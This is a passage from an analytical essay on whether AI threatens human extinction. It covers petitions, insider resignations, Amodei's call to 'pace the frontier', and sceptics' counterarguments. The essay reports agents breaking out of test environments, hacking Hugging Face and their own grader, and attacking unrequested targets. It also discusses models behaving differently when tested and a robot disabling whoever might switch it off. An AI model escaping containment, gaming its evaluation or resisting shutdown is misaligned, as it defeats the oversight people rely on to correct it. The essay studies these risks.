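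The Future of Life Institute again made a specific demand on 22 October 2025, when its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

In 2023 the institute had proposed pausing training for a minimum period, after which it might resume. The new ban would have no end date, and anyone who wanted to build superintelligence would first have to persuade both scientists and the public. The public could therefore block even a system that every expert considered safe. However, the pause would have immediately stopped all training beyond GPT-4, while the ban would let companies keep improving AI as long as they stopped short of superintelligence.

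That limit is unclear. The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says "most" cognitive tasks, a threshold that companies would reach sooner. The institute also did not say who would declare a scientific consensus or enforce the ban. Stuart Russell, who signed, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and said it simply required adequate safety measures. Other signatories may well have understood "prohibition" more literally.

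Euronews (2025) reported that more than 850 public figures were among the signatories on the first day. Their backgrounds were much more varied than in 2023. They included a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope on AI, Prince Harry, the American conservatives Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed too. The press release names no current head of a leading AI company.

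The Future of Life Institute's October newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatures. The statement's own site showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected on its copy of the petition. Elsewhere the Future of Life Institute has shown a total of 134,015, so the public count is at best approximate.

No major AI power has adopted the prohibition. As Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement*, 22 countries declared in September 2026 that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Campaigners have also asked for something milder, "a global slowdown through international agreements". Popular YouTube creators promoted the petition for this, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, in autumn 2026, and the Center for AI Safety is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

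### What the signatories agreed on

The 2023 statement is good evidence that its signatories thought the risk of extinction real enough to deserve attention and were willing to say so under their own names. It gives no probability, because a risk can deserve priority whether its chance is 1 per cent or 90 per cent. Bengio and Amodei have given estimates, though not of extinction alone. In 2023 Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent, and Amodei has put the chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent.

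Two people can also reach the same probability for opposite reasons. In his FAQ Bengio suggested splitting the question into four parts, each on the assumption that regulation stays much as it is:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will make such a system autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
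- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. Suppose one researcher gives A a 20 per cent chance and the other three 50 per cent each. Her total is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent. A second researcher thinks A is 90 per cent likely, agrees with her about B and C, and is 90 per cent confident in the defences. His total is 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.1, or just under 7 per cent. Both could sign the statement, although she probably thinks there is time for research, while he expects the systems soon and would fund defences.

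None of the three texts commits its signatories to a date for superintelligence or shows that they agreed on a remedy. When Hinton signed in May 2023, he wanted development to continue, and Amodei and Altman, who also signed, were leading it. Musk signed the call for a pause and launched his own AI company, xAI, within months. In 2025 Hinton signed the call for a prohibition, a clear change from 2023, when he thought even a six-month pause was unrealistic, though a person can call for a prohibition without expecting to get it.

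### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, set out the most pessimistic view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from how engineers make AI systems. Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing something. Nobody writes the model's goals, and nobody can reliably read them from the numbers or edit the numbers to insert a better goal. Engineers therefore can't fix a misbehaving model by finding a faulty line of code, as a programmer might with an ordinary program.

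Yudkowsky and Soares go further than Bostrom and argue that with current methods developers do not choose a system's goals at all. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. Their main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners with no calories. Someone who knew only what natural selection had rewarded would hardly have predicted this. In the same way, a system trained to be helpful might end up with a goal that merely went along with helpfulness in training. Once it was powerful enough to achieve that goal by other means, it would no longer need the people it once helped.

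The last step is that engineers cannot make AI safe the way they usually make a technology safe, by watching it fail and correcting it. They can test an alignment method only on systems too weak to take over, and it then has to work on the first system strong enough to do so. If it fails there, nobody is left to correct it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a report from MIRI, adds that companies are failing at much easier problems. Users can still trick current models into breaking their rules, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie despite their developers' efforts.

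Reviewers who took the danger seriously still disputed the book's certainty. The philosopher William MacAskill argued that a machine whose goals are slightly wrong need not want to get rid of everyone, and that developers, unlike natural selection, can study a system in many situations and retrain it. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the idea of a single try depends on a sudden leap in ability, which the book does little to establish. If progress is gradual, people may see serious failures in systems still too weak to win, and learn from them.

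Another school of thought accepts the authors' forecast of rapid progress but rejects their conclusion. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call it the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Its adherents expect the builders of superintelligence to keep it under control and use it to overpower their rivals, so they think it is urgent to build it first.

Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, so their policy does not depend on the book being right about everything. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times that many. Smaller runs, down to 10²², would need approval. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about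 $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The monitoring addresses Hinton's objection that China would not stop. Scher and colleagues agree with him that little would be achieved if the United States stopped alone, and estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

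## Warnings from inside the AI companies

Before they had products to sell, several founders of the leading AI companies said publicly that AI might end humanity. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, said on the forum LessWrong in 2011 that he ranked AI as the greatest danger of the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought such a machine was more likely to be indifferent to people than hostile. That December he, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI.

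Altman went ahead because he didn't believe anyone could prevent the development of AI. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop it anyway, and that someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, had better do it first. The email became public through a later lawsuit between the two men. The founders set up OpenAI as a non-profit and announced that it would work for the benefit of humanity as a whole, with no need to earn a return for investors. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

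The problem with this reasoning is that each person who acts on it gives the next person a stronger reason to do the same. OpenAI became another competitor to Google. In 2021 Dario Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, a rival to OpenAI that presented itself as more careful. Amodei still thinks the technology is coming whatever he does. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports on a 38-page essay from January 2026 in which he warned of civilisation-scale damage and called the arrival of superhuman AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable".

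### The 2024 resignations and the Right to Warn letter

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Its leaders, Jan Leike and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, had left OpenAI that April because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AGI approached. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported these terms, OpenAI dropped them.

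On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. The letter listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that barred criticism about risk, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other ways of raising concerns had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblowing laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried them was legal.

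Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter. It shows one reason outsiders could not infer much from employees' silence. But it is weak evidence of how many employees feared extinction, since someone could sign it out of concern about misinformation.

### The summer of 2026

By mid-2026, AI company heads were themselves talking about slowing down. According to AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, Anthropic called in early June for developers to slow or suspend their work, and in late July Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily so that society could catch up.

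Also in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow everyone down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for a collective slowdown.

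The statement called for building the means to slow or stop AI development, but not for using them, and it did not mention extinction. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and by then chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. The Center for AI Safety had given the same purpose for its one-sentence statement in 2023. Schulman also wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

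That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). In the OpenAI case, a large group of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small.

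### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said senior people softened their language for the press but told him privately that they were afraid. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

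*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. His colleagues could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should be making that decision alone. In an interview for Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its rivals, but expected that it would because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive and helped people justify pressing on.

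Some critics took the warnings for publicity, but Coxon's case fits that explanation poorly. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but he had attacked the company in the same posts.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, and he put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He gave Anthropic credit for its efforts but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

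Hubinger's estimate was more exact than Coxon's statement that AI *could* kill everyone, which would be true even if the chance were 1 per cent. Toby Ord's 2020 estimate had also been about one in ten, but it covered existential catastrophes of any kind over a century, while Hubinger's covered only extinction within ten years. Hubinger's figure averages roughly 1 per cent a year, but *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered current risks low, so most of the danger in his estimate must come from systems that nobody has built yet.

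Other employees joined in over the next two days. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising models more capable than their overseers. He wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more posts. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment" among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what probability he gave to literal extinction, but he thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly.

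These posts are good evidence that the fear is sincere and exists at several companies, but poor evidence of how common it is, because people who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to answer him. The writers also did not all reach their views independently. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, and a company that advertises its concern about safety will attract people who already share it. Unlike Bostrom, however, the writers could see models not yet released to the public. VandeHei and Allen thought it reckless to ignore their warnings for that reason, while admitting that the warnings were vague and that outsiders could not verify them.

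### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He began with the reasons for building AI. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentioned his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argued that if careful companies refused to build AI, people would lose these benefits or authoritarian governments would get the technology first. Anthropic had therefore tried to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, hoping that others would compete on safety.

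Amodei had not supported a pause in 2023, and he still thought that one would have made little sense. He had asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so using them to study the alignment of dangerous systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to study human psychology. Current models can do these things, and researchers can learn a great deal from their failures. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

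Bengio had once given much the same reason for not working on safeguards. It was a good reason to postpone some laboratory research, but the proposed pause was also meant to allow time for regulation. Amodei himself says that society needs time to deliberate about AI, and that would have been just as true in 2023.

Two things had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build the next generation. This is the recursive self-improvement that I. J. Good predicted in 1965. He wrote that it was beginning across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all".

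The second was the Hugging Face incident. The agents had attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They had also tried to hack the system that graded their performance, and some had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Amodei distinguished between how capable a system is and how badly its aims diverge from what people want. He argued that these agents did little damage because they were not capable enough to do more, and that a more capable group with the same aims could be catastrophic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

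By that timetable, such an attack would be possible in March 2027 at the earliest. It would still fall far short of extinction, and Amodei's case for anything worse rested on his expectation that the damage would grow as AI became more powerful. Clara Collier had earlier replied to Yudkowsky and Soares that gradual progress might give people early failures to learn from. The Hugging Face attack was such a failure, and Amodei wanted every frontier company to act as if it had happened to them. Even if Collier is right, the companies may not learn enough from it before the next one.

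He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
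2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult for competitors to arrange by themselves, so it would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Pacing meant that companies would take adequate time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. It did not mean halting training or technical progress. Amodei did not say how much time was adequate.

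### The replies

Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised outside oversight similar to Anthropic's, with "more to share soon". Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). That month, President Trump, whose government would have to arrange the third step, rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

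Altman ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, citing the work still to do on safety and alignment (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). He said that companies could not let egos or "incentives for profit" get in the way (IANS, *Sam Altman backs call for slower AI development, rules out OpenAI IPO*, 2026). This was the only reply to the call for slower AI development that had an immediate financial consequence, though OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic at the time and may have had ordinary business reasons to wait. It remained unclear how far any of the companies would limit themselves (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, 2026).

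The columnist Parmy Olson thought Amodei had asked for far too little. She argued in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) that if he agreed with Coxon, as he had said in television interviews, he should halt Anthropic's most advanced research, above all any work on agents that can build their own successors. She thought outside evaluators would only postpone the problem. Researchers say they can develop such agents safely in a closed environment, but OpenAI's agents had just escaped from one. Olson cited the biologists who voluntarily stopped certain gene-splicing experiments in 1974 until they had better safeguards. She also doubted that stopping would ruin Anthropic, since most businesses have yet to make good use of existing models and the company could earn a great deal by helping them.

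Amodei's reasons for founding Anthropic imply his answer, which is that less careful companies would take the lead if Anthropic stopped alone. That may be right, but the same argument would apply at any level of danger, so he cannot use it to decide when to stop. Olson's proposal to halt one company would do nothing about the others, but her commercial argument weakens the claim that Anthropic must build superintelligence to survive as a business.

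In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares based on a potential market of $30 trillion.

### What the companies did

The first of Amodei's three steps, giving evaluators the same access as employees, was the only one a company could take alone. These evaluators could tell the public whether the company was keeping its commitments, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust. But in the role he outlined, they could only check, report and advise. They could not stop a training run, so a company could admit them and continue at the same pace.

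OpenAI and Anthropic paused evaluations that summer after their models broke out of test environments. This was a change in behaviour, since no company had paused in response to the 2023 letter. But evaluations test existing models, so pausing them does not by itself slow the development of the next ones. Anthropic had also said recently that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to the Associated Press. In the week Coxon resigned, VandeHei and Allen still described the companies as going "full speed ahead" while all but begging for regulation or a global pause.

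Competition had already made the models harder for outsiders to monitor. Olson said that in the past year, for competitive reasons, both companies had hidden details of how their models process information. Coxon had worried that companies under pressure would "skip steps in the oversight process", and if Olson is right, this is a mild case of that. Amodei admitted that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside the models.

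Coxon told Mills that models know when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, as Bostrom had warned in 2014. Employee-level access would let embedded evaluators see whether a company ran the tests it had promised, but it would not make the results more reliable.

Anthropic also had a growing business to protect. Karpf noted that it had made a profit for two quarters in a row. It was also preparing its share offering while its chief executive called for a slowdown. Altman had said that, given everything happening with safety, this was an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public. The same reasoning seems to apply to Anthropic, since shareholders who buy because they expect rapid growth may give a company another reason not to slow down.

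## The case that the threat is speculative or remote

Many AI experts have never accepted that AI threatens human survival. Some pointed to limits on what machines could do, or would soon be able to do, but progress since 2023 has overtaken most of these claims. Others doubt that a capable machine would seek power, that ability in a laboratory quickly turns into power in the world, or that anyone can infer extinction from the evidence so far. These doubts still stand, and better models alone do not settle them.

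### Too far away to work on

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He allowed that there might be killer robots in the far future. In his comparison, people might also overcrowd Mars one day, but nobody has landed there yet, so there is nothing useful to do about it. Ng was both predicting that dangerous machines were very far off and judging that any work on the problem now would be wasted.

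Oren Etzioni polled leading researchers, found that most put superintelligence more than 25 years away, and concluded that experts did not see it as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *MIT Technology Review* in November 2016 that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. Someone can expect it in 40 years and still think it dangerous, so a question about dates cannot show that experts are unworried.

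In *Human Compatible*, Russell added that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also thought Ng had picked the wrong comparison, because the AI industry was already trying to build machines as capable as people. Russell likened this to moving the human race to Mars without asking what it would breathe there.

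The asteroid comparison works better against Ng's forecast than against his point about wasted effort, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, whereas in 2015 nobody knew how anyone would build a dangerous AI system. Amodei says much the same about the models of 2023, but not about current ones. Ng's forecast has also held up badly, since by July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies were warning that their employers might be close to automating AI research. In 2023 Ng said he still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, a doubt that does not depend on when advanced AI arrives.

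### No drive to dominate

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 article for *Scientific American* that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the will to dominate. Humans care about status and power because they descend from social primates that competed for both. Machines have no such ancestry, so LeCun expects them to have only the drives that engineers give them. He has also remarked that the desire for power is not correlated with intelligence in people.

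Bostrom answered that a machine needs no such drive, because resources and continued existence help with almost any goal. Russell made the same argument to LeCun in a public Facebook exchange that October, using the example of a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. If the reward is 1 and there is a probability p that somebody will switch the robot off on the way, its expected reward is 1 − p when it leaves people alone. If it can disable that person first, its expected reward is 1. Disabling the person therefore gives a higher expected reward however small p is, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

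LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would build such a robot without safeguards. The engineer could add a penalty c for disabling anyone. Disabling someone would then be worth 1 − c, and the robot would leave people alone as long as c was larger than p. If it misbehaved in some other way, engineers could add another term, much as societies pass new laws. Russell worries that a penalty covers only what somebody thought to forbid. LeCun's method works if people discover each omission while they can still correct the machine. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how competent the robot's designers will be.

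Some mathematics supports Russell's argument. In 2021 Alex Turner and several colleagues proved that in a broad class of simple environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps options open, which usually means not letting anyone switch the system off. The theorem covers ideal planners. Turner, who later worked at Google DeepMind, has since warned against applying it directly to trained models, which are not ideal planners and may not pursue a fixed goal.

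The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. This counts against LeCun's assumption that machines will have only the drives their makers choose. The break-in is much weaker evidence of a general tendency to seek power, and nobody has shown that a current model has a lasting aim of gaining it. LeCun could fairly say that OpenAI's engineers had left out some safeguards and have now added them.

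### From ability to power

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accepted that AI methods might improve quickly but denied that the world would change as fast. They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades and left people in control. An invention has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Factories gained little from electric motors for almost 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work to suit the motors.

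Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. One of their examples was a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and people are unlikely to give a system control of a power grid if they don't yet trust it in a hospital ward.

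Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They argued that humans dominate the planet largely because of their tools and institutions, and that AI will be one of those tools. They therefore favored familiar methods of control, such as restricting what a system can access, monitoring it and cutting it off when it misbehaves. They thought a machine that took instructions too literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

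Bostrom's treacherous turn directly challenges that last point, because a machine that understood its situation would do the errands perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor regarded this kind of deception as an engineering problem that researchers could study and defend against. Whether they are right depends on how well people can detect the deception, and nobody can yet judge that with much confidence.

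Amadori and colleagues use the term "replacement doctrine" for a broad group of views that AI will take over many human tasks without ending civilisation or upsetting the balance of power between states. Its adherents disagree about how much work people will lose, but even those who expect machines to do nearly all of it think people will still take part in the economy as owners and consumers.

AI companies are adopting AI quickly, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. At Google, the share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44 per cent in April 2026 to 91 per cent in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). A software laboratory has no patients to protect and few regulators to satisfy, so it can reorganise in months. If the danger comes from automated AI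 research, slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers little protection. A system that breaks out of a test can also do damage before anyone adopts it, although the damage at Hugging Face was small.

Later in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay with Daniel Kokotajlo and other contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to a machine takeover. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could replace people at almost everything, and that a system able to do so would not be normal if it arrived and went into use soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether such a system will arrive soon, a question about capability that remains open. The claim that institutions slow down the effects of AI has held up better, at least outside the AI industry.

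The columnist Andrew Sharp accepts even more about capability. In *Some of All Fears*, written ten days after Coxon resigned, Sharp (2026) was sure that "some version of recursively self-improving AI" would exist soon if it did not already. He doubted that such systems would have a will of their own, or that people would have no recourse if they did. Going through the usual routes to disaster, he argued that bioweapons are very hard to make, that launching nuclear weapons requires several people to confirm the order, and that an attack could not erase every bank record because most large companies and financial institutions keep offline backups.

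Sharp also argued that the industry's past alarms count against its credibility. In 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a model now long obsolete, too dangerous to release. False alarms are a reason to discount the people who raise them, but they provide little evidence about a system a thousand times more capable. Sharp's obstacles are real, but several of them are people, and Hinton feared that a machine could persuade people to act for it. Sharp's complaint that the warnings are vague is stronger, because nobody can check whether a safeguard would stop an unspecified attack.

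### A chain of untested assumptions

A more academic objection is that the case for AI causing human extinction rests on many untested assumptions. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for these assumptions in peer-reviewed research. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of scholarly work, and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and papers that did not focus on existential risk from AI, they had 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one, noting how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and what economic and material conditions it assumed.

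Bareis and colleagues found that many papers defined AI by comparing it with people, and that a considerable share linked a loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or free will. These papers often moved from AI to AGI without explaining how one would become the other. Probability estimates were common but inconsistent. One paper concluded that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another estimated that a particular type of AI system could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make their authors seem more precise than they are.

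Almost none of the papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, money, data centres and political support. They portrayed AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply grow. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who pointed to slowing hardware progress and to research that yields less for the same effort. He argued that any method of improving AI eventually meets limits of resources or physics, and that forecasts of runaway growth are extraordinary claims that require "correspondingly extraordinary evidence".

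The review is good evidence that much of the academic literature is careless, but it weakens the main argument less, because neither Bostrom nor Russell relies on machine consciousness. A system can plan well and pursue the wrong goal without being aware of anything. The review also covers only articles in two indexes up to September 2024, so it leaves out the books with the fullest versions of the argument and all developments in 2025 and 2026. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the indexes do not cover all views in the field and that critics seem to publish elsewhere. A paper's failure to mention chips also does not show that chips will run short. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend almost $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone.

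These criticisms do not refute the objection about inference. When an argument depends on several uncertain steps, their probabilities multiply to a small number, even if each step looks plausible. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. His figures were 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised this estimate to more than 10 per cent.

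Nobody can check estimates such as Carlsmith's 40 per cent chance that safe systems will prove much harder to build than dangerous ones. But people who ignore the danger because it is speculative are also making a very low estimate from the same evidence. The review gives reasons to distrust both estimates. Poor evidence for a danger is not evidence of safety, so the review does not support its further conclusion that policymakers should treat existential risk as a "wishful worry", a problem that would be nice to have compared with present ones.

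### A claim from 2025 and the record of 2026

Sceptics seldom name the observations that would change their minds, but Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis came close in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper dated 30 November 2025. He wrote that the argument for catastrophe requires sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. He held that nobody had observed any of these in the sixty years since I. J. Good's paper, and that people should therefore become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. By that reasoning, observing any of them in 2026 should count as evidence of the danger.

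El Louadi doubted self-improvement because experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles, people had invented every major advance in design, and performance had risen smoothly with computing power, without suddenly accelerating. He also argued that returns were shrinking. Since 2020, annual research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This last comparison is weak because gains on any test have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent.

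In September 2026 Amodei attributed a sharp acceleration in AI mainly to self-improvement. A month later, however, Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a new model, that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research while humans remained involved. The report put AI's share of the laboratory's production code at more than 75 per cent, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

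On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, which described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the recent progress of the laboratory, which had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that "recursive self-improvement" is the newspaper's summary, not a direct quotation from Kavukcuoglu, and that the interview gives no figure for how much the method helped. Posts claiming that DeepMind had "cracked" self-improving AI went well beyond what he said.

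The report and the interview conflict less than they seem to, partly because the report came out with the first of the four models and the interview followed the last. AI can also make part of the work much faster without speeding up the whole very much. Suppose writing code takes 30 per cent of the time needed to produce a new model, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The whole job then takes 73 per cent of the original time (70 + 3), so progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, sped up a key part of Gemini's software by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by about 1 per cent.

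Experts disagree about how to interpret these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, an expert workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two camps. One sees the use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps followed by very rapid progress that people struggle to understand or control. The other sees it as a mundane extension of the software tools that researchers already use. The arithmetic above is consistent with both views, because the gain stays modest while people do the remaining 70 per cent but grows quickly if AI takes over that part too.

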